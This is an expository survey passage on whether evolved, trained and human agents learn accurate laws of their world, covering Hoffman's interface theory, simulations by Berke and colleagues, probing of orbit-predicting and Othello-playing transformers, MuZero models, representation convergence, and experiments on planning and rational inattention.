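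The theory is still far from describing even an agent as simple as the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium measures the concentration of sugar as it swims. If the concentration is rising, it keeps going, and if it is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This works because sugar is usually more concentrated nearer its source, a law the cell can exploit without having to learn it. Biologists describe the cell as modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their own models of it are systems of chemical reactions. Wentworth wants a general method for working out from such a system what it represents about the world, but he does not yet have one.

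## Simulated evolution with one goal and with many

Researchers have also simulated natural selection on computers to test whether it favours animals that perceive the world accurately or animals that perceive only what helps them survive and reproduce. The simulations model how animals perceive states, such as how much food a place holds, and not how they learn laws.

The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues that selection favours animals that perceive only what helps them survive and reproduce. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare the senses to a computer desktop in *The interface theory of perception*. An icon helps the user open a file, but its colour and position on the screen resemble nothing inside the computer. One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because the glass is shiny and brown like a female. Mark et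 al. (2010) point out that an interface can also save time and energy because it needs less information.

### Sorting by payoff or by quantity

The argument depends on payoffs that peak at an intermediate amount of a resource. For example, a plant dies with too little water or too much. Suppose a place can hold from 1 to 11 units of a resource, and the corresponding payoffs to an animal that feeds there are 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0. The animal sees each place as either red or green. It chooses between two places with different amounts, drawn at random, and picks the colour with the higher average payoff. If both places look the same, it picks either.

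| What looks green | Average payoff of green | Average payoff of red | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 units | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 to 11 units | 11 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 4 to 8 units | 15.2 | 4 | 12.1 |

The first two animals sort places by quantity, since every green place holds more than every red one. The second does as well as any animal that sorts by quantity. The third sorts by payoff and does better than both, although it cannot tell 1 unit from 11. In this debate, perception is "accurate" if it preserves the order of the amounts, so the first two animals count as accurate and the third does not.

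Hoffman's group ran evolutionary games with payoffs of this shape. Simulated animals took turns choosing territories, and those that collected higher payoffs left more offspring. Animals that sorted by payoff drove the accurate ones to extinction.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned this result into a theorem about two strategies. An organism using the Truth strategy finds the state of the world that most probably caused each sensation, and picks the sensation for which that state has the highest payoff. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible causes for each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

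In their example, there are three foods and two sensations.

| Food | How common it is | Chance that it causes sensation 1 | Chance that it causes sensation 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sensation 1 most probably comes from food B and sensation 2 from food C. The Truth organism picks sensation 1 because B has a higher payoff than C. But sensation 2 has a one in five chance of coming from A, the rare and very nutritious food. The average payoff is 6.6 for sensation 2 and 5 for sensation 1, so the Fitness-only organism picks sensation 2 and does better.

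The Fitness-only strategy can never have a lower expected payoff on its first choice, because it picks the highest average by definition. Prakash and colleagues then estimate how often it does strictly better. If |*X*| is the number of possible sensations, they conclude that, across all payoff functions and starting probabilities, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least

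$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

This is one third for four sensations and 98% for a hundred.

The fraction is based on how often the two strategies would have the same favourite if their choices were unrelated. But both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. If each sensation had only one possible cause, for instance, they would always make the same choice, however many sensations there were. The 98% figure therefore depends on how uncertain the cause of each sensation is, which the formula leaves out.

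A more basic problem is that both organisms have the same senses and differ only in how they use what they sense. The theorem therefore compares two decision rules and does not show that selection makes the senses inaccurate. The Truth organism loses because it acts as if its best guess were certain. If it used the probabilities of all three foods, it would also earn 6.6. The Fitness-only organism needs correct averages, which in the theorem it calculates from correct probabilities for every state of the world.

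### Many goals and one way of seeing

Hoffman's games gave each animal a single payoff function. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when an animal has several goals. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog perceives only whether a pool suits its eggs, very salty water and fresh water look the same to it, and it will often go hungry.

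The frog could avoid this problem if pools looked different when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues assume that perception cannot change with the goal. They cite visual illusions in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Other psychologists dispute the general claim, so Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on it.

Their simulations used 11 amounts of a resource and two colours, as in the example above. Each run started with 1,000 agents, and each agent had a random colour for each amount. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faced between 2 and 11 options and one payoff function, drawn from a fixed set. Every function peaked between the lowest and highest amounts. The agent knew the current function, worked out which colour gave the higher payoff, and chose an option of that colour. It could therefore change its actions to suit its goal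 while its colours stayed fixed. Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each inherited colour had a one in a thousand chance of switching. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals.

| Number of goals | Runs in which the most common agent was accurate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

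With one goal, the few accurate winners were mostly lucky. Their payoffs happened to be higher towards one end of the range, so sorting by payoff also preserved the order of the amounts. With 2,000 goals, 82% of all agents in the last generation split the amounts as evenly as possible, five in one colour and six in the other. Such an agent can only distinguish small amounts from large ones, much like the first animal in the earlier table, which did worst with a single goal.

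Only about 1% of the possible colourings are accurate, and most mutations of an accurate agent make it inaccurate. Selection still found the accurate colourings in nearly every run with 2,000 goals. The theorems about optimal agents could not show this. However, the search was fairly easy because there were only 2,048 possible colourings.

Accurate perception may not require hundreds of goals. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues gave each agent two goals and varied how much the two payoff curves overlapped. Accurate perception evolved in about 10% of runs when the curves were almost identical, 91% when they shared half their area, and 100% when they shared a tenth. The curves were also broader than in the first set, which may partly explain why two goals were enough here when five had not been earlier.

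The result also depends on how many features an animal can perceive. Berke and colleagues expect that an animal able to perceive more features than it has goals could devote one feature to each goal and sort that feature by payoff. They did not simulate this case, but the reasoning fits the earlier examples, in which gardeners with different goals wanted the same knowledge when they had little capacity and different knowledge when they had slightly more.

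### Combining smell and sight

Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the best strategies. In his version of Hoffman's model, an animal chooses among three resources. One part of the animal measures a property of each resource on a scale from 0 to 1 and sends one of four signals. Another part picks the resource with the highest-ranked signal. If the payoff is a bell curve centred on 0.5, the best accurate signals yield 0.479 and the best signals of any kind yield 0.675.

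Martínez then adds a second source of information. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. He supposes that a weak smell is best on dark trees, with a peak at 0.2, and a strong smell is best on light trees, with a peak at 0.8. The two kinds of tree are equally common. The tree's colour is available to the part of the beetle that makes the choice, but not to the part that smells the tree.

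| Signals about smell | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Follow the payoffs on light trees only | 0.395 |
| Follow both payoff curves at once | 0.438 |
| Preserve the order of smells | 0.661 |

A signal that means "good smell" is of little use when the bark determines which smells are good. It is better to signal how strong the smell is and let the part of the beetle that can see the tree determine whether that strength is good. Accurate signals win once the two peaks are more than about one standard deviation (0.15) apart.

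The comparison is not quite even, because the beetle with accurate signals prefers strong smells on light trees and weak smells on dark ones, while its rivals rank their signals the same way on every tree. Some of its advantage may come from this flexibility. Berke and colleagues' simulations do not have this problem, since all their agents could choose either colour depending on the current goal.

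### What defenders of the interface theory reply

Hoffman and Singh considered agents with several goals in 2012. Berke and colleagues report that they saw "no principled reason why" more payoff functions would produce accurate perception, but left the question open until someone modelled it. The 2022 simulations provide such a reason, at least for smooth payoffs and fixed perception. A defender of the interface theory could still say that the winning agents' perception is an interface, because payoffs alone shaped it. Berke and colleagues agree, but add that the best interface for many goals is also accurate.

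A related objection is that payoffs change over time. Prakash and colleagues reply that at any moment both strategies face the same payoffs, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. This is true if the organism always knows the current payoffs. But suppose food A goes bad and its payoff drops from 20 to 1. The average payoff of sensation 1 is now 3.5, compared with 2.8 for sensation 2. An organism that remembers only the old averages will keep choosing sensation 2, while one that knows how likely each food is can calculate the new averages and switch to sensation 1.

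*Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind, in which the densities of two resources rise and fall slightly out of step. A species that adapts to the initial payoffs does better at first than one that roughly tracks both densities, but worse in the long run. Angelucci and colleagues call the model a sketch, and it seems to favour the tracking species, since the other never adjusts when the payoffs change.

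The defenders' broadest argument is that payoffs rarely follow the structure of the world. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) count all the ways of assigning payoffs to states. They prove that the share preserving a given structure, such as the order of amounts, approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow. With 11 amounts and 11 possible payoffs, for example, only about one assignment in 400,000 never switches between rising and falling as the amount increases. *Interfacing consciousness*, a 2024 restatement of the theory, relies on this argument to conclude that when someone sees an apple, the probability that one is really there is "almost certainly zero".

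Counting every assignment equally raises the same difficulty as counting goals. In most of these assignments, the payoff jumps at random from one amount to the next, whereas a plant that thrives on six litres of water will usually do fairly well on five. Berke and colleagues' own payoffs also peaked in the middle, so none of them preserved order, and accurate perception still evolved. They accept that accurate perception would not have evolved if the payoffs had jumped at random under every goal, because no way of sorting the amounts would then have suited many goals. The simulations show that many smooth payoffs and a fixed way of seeing are enough to produce accurate perception. Biologists would have to study real animals in the wild to find out whether their payoffs are smooth and varied enough.

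### From states to laws

The agents in these simulations had no laws to learn. Berke and colleagues' agents knew what every amount was worth under every goal, and Prakash and colleagues' organisms knew how likely each sensation was to come from each food. They evolved a way of sorting states. But an animal that sees two colours in effect has two internal states, and an agent can also use internal states to record what form a law takes.

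Suppose plots of soil take between 1 and 11 days to dry after rain. Each plot's drying time is a law that predicts dry soil from rain. A gardener can remember only one of two labels for each plot. If she grows a single crop that does best where the soil dries in six days, and the payoffs are those in the first table, she should label the plots that dry in four to eight days "good" and the rest "bad". If she might grow any of many crops, each suited to a different drying time, Berke and colleagues' result suggests that she should label the plots "fast" and "slow". She would then know a fact about the soil that she could use for any crop. Similarly, the gardener who was unsure of her goal did best by learning the rain law.

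The assumption that perception stays fixed when goals change is, if anything, more plausible when applied to an agent's knowledge of laws. Psychologists disagree about whether hunger changes how an animal sees the world, but a farmer who decides to plant a different crop cannot observe the past year's rainfall again.

The smoothness assumption is harder to carry over. Drying times have an order, and similar times suit similar crops. A law about whether dark clouds bring rain or dry weather has only two forms, so it has no middle range for an agent to confuse with the extremes. The simulations also had only one feature to sort. They suggest how a gardener with many goals should divide up drying times, but not whether she should use her limited memory for drying times or for insects.

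## Which laws trained neural networks infer

Researchers can find out which laws a neural network learns by training it on data from a simulated world whose laws they wrote. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures its errors on the training task. The loss takes the place of a goal in these experiments, since learning a law helps the network during training only if it lowers the loss. But the designers chose the loss, and the trained network need not have the goal of reducing it. Some of the networks below only make predictions and do not choose actions.

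### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Both regularities are laws in the sense used here, but Newton's also covers falling apples and spacecraft.

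Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also infers Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. The network's predictions were almost perfect, and one step ahead, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

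The test for Newton's law relies on the idea that a learner's assumptions affect how it generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks whose right answers were simple functions of this state. They trained a copy of the network a little further on each task (fine-tuning) and compared its answers on new orbits. A network that generalised from the Newtonian state would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

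They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. It did poorly on our solar system, even when given the correct force at 1% of the positions. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). It recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state.

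This comparison is somewhat uneven because the simple method was given the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the orbit. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two points on each test orbit, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the program again found a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ. The program will fit some formula to any set of predictions, so none of these formulas is necessarily a law that the network contains. But five unrelated formulas suggest that no single rule produced the network's answers.

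In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. However, the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and stronger models have since replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about current language models.

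The orbit network's training task never required it to compute a force. Its predictions were already nearly perfect, so Newton's law was relevant to that task only if it could improve them.

### How much of an Othello board a network tracks

In the board game Othello, the training task seems to require more knowledge of the hidden structure. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

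In 2023, Kenneth Li and co-authors published a study of Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million weights and that over 99% of its predictions are legal. Li and co-authors looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small models trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probes identified the contents of a square 88% to 98% of the time.

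The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board itself. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, is less able to do this, and Li's linear probes were right less than 80% of the time. Neel Nanda and co-authors then found that linear probes do much better when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. The first probes had missed structure because the researchers' labels didn't match how the network represents the board. When researchers change this internal representation, the network predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, which shows that it uses the representation to make its predictions.

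*MetaOthello* (2026) explains that "world model" in this line of research means an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. A board position is a state, so finding it inside a network is only indirect evidence that the network has learned a law. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing a linear probe's accuracy with a baseline that assumes no disc is ever flipped. The probe was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Since only flips create the gap, the network must be computing the effects of the flipping rule.

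Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion by giving networks a new task. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, until each type's top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. They then labelled boards 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled move sequences. A learner that relied on the board would give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (ideal), the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. All five types were worse at distinguishing two boards if the same moves were legal on both.

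| Type of network | Telling boards apart when their legal moves are the same | Telling boards apart when their legal moves differ |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This looks like the effect of relevance, since differences between boards that don't change the legal moves don't affect the next prediction.

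But the networks may still have the information. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads each move once, so it has to carry forward whatever it will need later. Two boards with the same legal moves now will often have different legal moves a few turns later, so an RNN that predicts legal moves 99% of the time can't have discarded all the differences between such boards. Yet the RNN also tended to confuse these boards when the labels were random. The test seems to show which distinctions a network uses most readily for a new task, while probes show what information it holds. Another of Vafa and colleagues' results fits this reading. When the new task was to determine which colour had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

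### A shorter memory and a different law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three changes that led a transformer to represent the force of gravity. The first concerned how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Without accurate positions, the network could not compute the distances it needed to calculate the force.

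Finer bins make this harder. In experiments with a simple oscillation, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the network's map of positions was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of data. Keeping the map equally accurate with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors in one prediction affected the next and grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They therefore also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than a network with bins for every amount of training data they tried.

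Even then, a network that could use the last 100 positions mostly represented ellipses. The third change was to let it use only the last two.

| Positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The reason lies in how gravity works. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet's next position **r** is approximately

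$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}+\mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the acceleration **a** from the sun's pull. A network with only two positions can predict the next one by computing this acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along the curve. This gives better long-range predictions because errors in individual positions tend to cancel out.

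Context length, the number of past positions the network can use, is a form of capacity. Changing it changed which law the network mainly relied on, much as the gardener with five internal states did best to switch from the rain law to the soil law. The change was less complete than in her case, since an *R*² of 0.9 means that each network still carried much of the information about the other law. The network with less capacity was worse at the task but represented the more general law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

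Their network did not learn all of Newton's law. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, some suns were ten times heavier than others. The same two positions there lead to different next positions depending on the sun's mass, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate that mass.

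The experiment also shows that what researchers find in a network depends on what they test for. A researcher who probed only for forces in the network with 100 positions would have concluded that it had learned gravity imperfectly, and would have missed that it represented ellipses almost exactly. Vafa and colleagues tested their network for Newtonian quantities but not for ellipses. It may have relied on ellipses too, although its poor map of positions makes this uncertain.

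### Models that serve one reward

Unlike a network that only predicts orbits, MuZero learns a model in order to plan its actions. The model predicts only rewards, future values and MuZero's own choices, not what the board or screen will look like. In principle it can therefore leave out whatever those predictions don't require, as a model should under the theory of value equivalence.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The agents' learned models accurately predicted the rewards MuZero would get over the next few steps if it acted as it usually did. The errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also bad at estimating the value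 of better policies that the same agents learned later.

MuZero plans by searching through possible actions, guided by learned preferences about which ones to consider. When He and colleagues removed these preferences, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks. The preferences had kept the search close to MuZero's usual behaviour, where the model was most accurate. Such an agent learns the laws that matter for what it already does, which makes it harder to discover better behaviour by planning.

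Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can favour a wrong model when the model's predictions are random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that makes random predictions with the correct probabilities will be off by 10 half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of only 25, even if no such state exists. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of how much the model's predictions vary. The wrong model still gets the average value right, and they prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values one step ahead. An agent with one reward can therefore have a low loss even if its model describes the environment incorrectly.

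### What several goals add

A second goal can distinguish models that look the same under the first. An action with an average value of 5 might always lead to a state worth 5, or it might lead to states worth 0 and 10 with equal probability. Suppose the second goal makes the state that was worth 5 worth 10 and the other two worth 0. The action is then worth 10 if it always leads to that state and 0 if it leads to the other two.

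*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to recover a model of the environment from agents that never learned to predict the next state. Such an agent learns only the value of each action under each of its goals. The method searches for the transition probabilities that make all these values consistent with one another. The paper proves that, in a finite environment with random outcomes, the values determine the model if the agent has as many suitably varied goals as the environment has states. When outcomes are not random, a single goal is usually enough.

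In experiments, agents often needed fewer goals than the proofs require. In a small maze of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when each move had a fixed result. Four goals were enough when wind could affect the agent's movement, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. With a simulated robot arm, four goals about position produced a model good enough to plan for goals about speed. Agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

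The most relevant experiment used a simulated car in a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained some agents only on goals about the car's position and others only on goals about its velocity, and recovered nearly identical models from the two groups. This is good experimental evidence that agents with different goals can learn the same laws. But position and velocity influence each other in this environment, so an agent that cares about either has to take account of both. The experiment does not show what happens when goals depend on separate features, as with the vegetable grower's soil and the fruit grower's insects. Like the theorem by Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent's values contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

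*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) found a similar effect in transformers that only make predictions. The environment was a map of 5,075 real cities, and the seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and determining whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw the cities' ID numbers and the answers to the tasks, but never the coordinates.

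Networks that learned a single task usually reached high accuracy, but their internal arrangements of the cities depended on the task. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, while learning angles produced a surface. To compare networks, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between cities in one network match those in another, up to a maximum of 1. When each network learned two or three tasks, the average CKA rose to about 0.85 in several layers, even between networks with no task in common, because each added task rules out some of the many arrangements that would work for a single task.

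Extra tasks can also make a law easier to learn. No network learned the line-crossing task when trained on it alone, but networks learned it when Park combined it with any of the other six. He suspects that the other task gave the network a map of the cities, which it could use to work out whether the lines cross.

All seven tasks depend on the same coordinates, so Park's experiment, like the one with the car, favours agreement. It also shows that a network with a shared map may not apply new knowledge widely. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and taught it about 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic. Learning distances for these cities did not make the network better at the other tasks involving them, but learning angles instead improved it at all of them.

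### Whether large networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs differ and some learn from pictures and others from text. One reason they gave is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Park's results support this reason, though he points out that he tested only one type of network.

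Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute how much the networks agree. Their paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shows that making networks larger can raise their similarity scores even when the networks have not become meaningfully more alike. The researchers correct each score by comparing it with the scores that arise by chance when the items are shuffled. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappears, but the networks still agree about which items are close neighbours. For example, two networks might place the same pictures closest to a picture of a beagle but differ in how close they place them, or in how they place dogs as a group relative to cars.

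*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that measures of overall structure and measures of close neighbours differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is not enough to show that networks agree only about close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares four studies and finds that they reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because they use different criteria. At present, the claim that networks increasingly agree about neighbours has better support than the claim that they converge on a single representation.

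Even if two networks agree about which items are neighbours, they agree only on how to group items and may have learned different laws. For example, both could treat similar orbits as neighbours while one computes forces and the other fits ellipses.

The networks in these comparisons are also not independent, since most have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose where to point them. A stronger test would compare learners that differ in both data sources and design, and check whether they still agree in unfamiliar cases.

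The image classifiers mentioned earlier, which have to give consistent answers at several resolutions, are designed differently from standard ones but still learn from ordinary images. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how Stanislav Fort and co-authors searched for small changes to a picture that would make one of these classifiers misidentify it. Turning a "cloud" into a "mountain" meant adding a dark outline, so that the white of the cloud looked like snow. Turning an "elephant" into a "dinosaur" meant colouring it green and adding spikes. People can see why these changes would suggest a mountain or a dinosaur.

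This result is tentative, because a search can miss subtle changes that do exist. In late 2024, a group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that stronger attacks fooled these classifiers nearly every time. The earlier attacks may therefore have produced human-like changes partly because they were weak.

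## Which regularities people notice, in the laboratory and in the field

People's minds are harder to inspect than neural networks, so researchers ask people what they noticed, vary how much they can gain by noticing it, and look for mistakes that persist despite experience. In laboratory tasks, people mostly attend to what matters. But most of the Indonesian seaweed farmers in one field study had paid no attention to something that affected every harvest.

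### Planning a route through a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people plan with a simplified version of a problem. Participants moved a blue circle to a goal through a maze on an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had the same black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles whose positions varied. Participants could see the whole maze, so they only had to decide which obstacles to take into account and didn't have to search for them.

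In the theory behind the experiment, each obstacle represents one cause and its effect: moving into it leaves the circle where it is. A simplified version of the maze, which Ho and colleagues call a construal, includes some obstacles and ignores the rest. The value of a construal *c* is

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, *U*(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step lowers *U* by 1, so an obstacle is worth including if doing so saves more than one step. Suppose ignoring an obstacle would lead someone into a dead end and add six steps. Including it then raises the construal's value by 6 − 1 = 5. Including an obstacle in a far corner saves no steps, so the best construal leaves it out, much as Gabaix's agents ignore small influences entirely.

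With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of each and assumed that people are more likely to use the better ones. From this they calculated the probability that a participant would take a particular obstacle into account.

After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The first experiment used 12 mazes, and the analysis covered 161 people. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were useful according to the theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability.

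Such ratings depend on how well people can report their own thoughts, and people may also remember an obstacle only because they passed close to it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four more mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared at the first move, so participants had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 of them saw pairs of locations and said which one in each pair had contained an obstacle. They were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that were useful according to the theory.

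Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group looked at each maze for as long as an earlier participant had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. After Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered, the theory still predicted the planners' answers. Its predictions were related to the planners' accuracy almost as strongly as before (a coefficient of 0.58 instead of 0.65), but to their confidence less than half as strongly. In another experiment, obstacles were invisible until participants pointed at them with a mouse, and participants tended to uncover the useful ones and look at them for longer.

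The experiments involved 825 people, not counting the control groups, and produced nine measures of attention. Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the start and how often a standard search program would run into it. For every measure, leaving out the theory's predictions caused the largest or second-largest drop in statistical fit. The measures where it came second included all three sets of awareness ratings from the first 12 mazes, for which an obstacle's distance from the path mattered more. People therefore seem to select what is useful for planning, but they also notice what is near their path.

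The experiments don't explain how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues' calculation requires planning a route for each of the 128 construals, which takes more work than planning once with every obstacle included, so the regress objection applies here too. They present the calculation as a standard for judging people's choices and leave the question of how people come close to that standard to later research.

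### Whether attention rises with the stakes

According to the economic theory of rational inattention, people gather information as long as its benefit to their later choices outweighs the effort of gathering it. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this by showing people a screen of red and blue balls. Participants chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. They could take as long as they liked, so anyone who found counting effortless would have been right every time. Most people made mistakes, which suggests that attention required effort from them.

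The first of four experiments tested whether people adjust their attention or keep it fixed and choose somewhat randomly. In the second case, adding a new option could never make them choose an old one more often. Under rational inattention, it could. Suppose, for example, that the soil in the garden is equally likely to be acid or not, and testing it costs 2.

| Crop | Payoff on acid soil | Payoff on other soil |
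|---|---|---|
| Beans | 10 | 10 |
| Blueberries | 11 | 5 |
| Cabbages | 5 | 30 |

If the gardener can grow only beans or blueberries, a soil test would raise her expected payoff by just 0.5, so she plants beans without testing. If she can also grow cabbages, a test raises her expected payoff from 17.5 to 20.5, which is worth the cost. When the soil turns out to be acid, she plants blueberries, which she never chose before. Dean and Neligh gave people a choice of this kind and found that adding an option made them choose an existing one more often.

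The second experiment varied the reward for a correct choice. Suppose someone is right with probability *p*₁ for a small reward *r*₁ and with probability *p*₂ for a larger reward *r*₂. If they allocate their attention well, they can't gain by swapping the amounts of attention they give to the two tasks:

$$r_1p_1+r_2p_2\ \ge\ r_1p_2+r_2p_1\quad\text{and therefore}\quad (r_2-r_1)(p_2-p_1)\ge 0$$

A larger reward should therefore not make people less accurate. Dean and Neligh found that 81% of participants showed no significant violation of this condition or of a second one, that people make the best choice given what they have noticed. They admit that this test is easy to pass.

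They also tested a more precise version of the theory, in which every bit of information has the same price. Arumugam and colleagues used a penalty of this type for their simulated agents. When two states are equally likely, the probability *p* of a correct choice should then satisfy

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{r/\lambda}$$

where *r* is the reward and λ depends on the price of information. Doubling the reward squares the odds of being right. Someone who is right 60% of the time should improve to 69% if the reward doubles and to 84% if it quadruples. Participants typically responded less strongly than this.

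The assumption that every bit of information takes the same effort to acquire failed a second test too. In the fourth experiment, the payoffs were the same for many different numbers of red balls, so under this assumption people should have been equally accurate for all of those numbers. But they found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than to tell 51 from 50. The journal version, Dean and Neligh (2023), also rejects the assumption. Some distinctions therefore take people much more effort than others, so a limit on bits doesn't fully describe their limited capacity.

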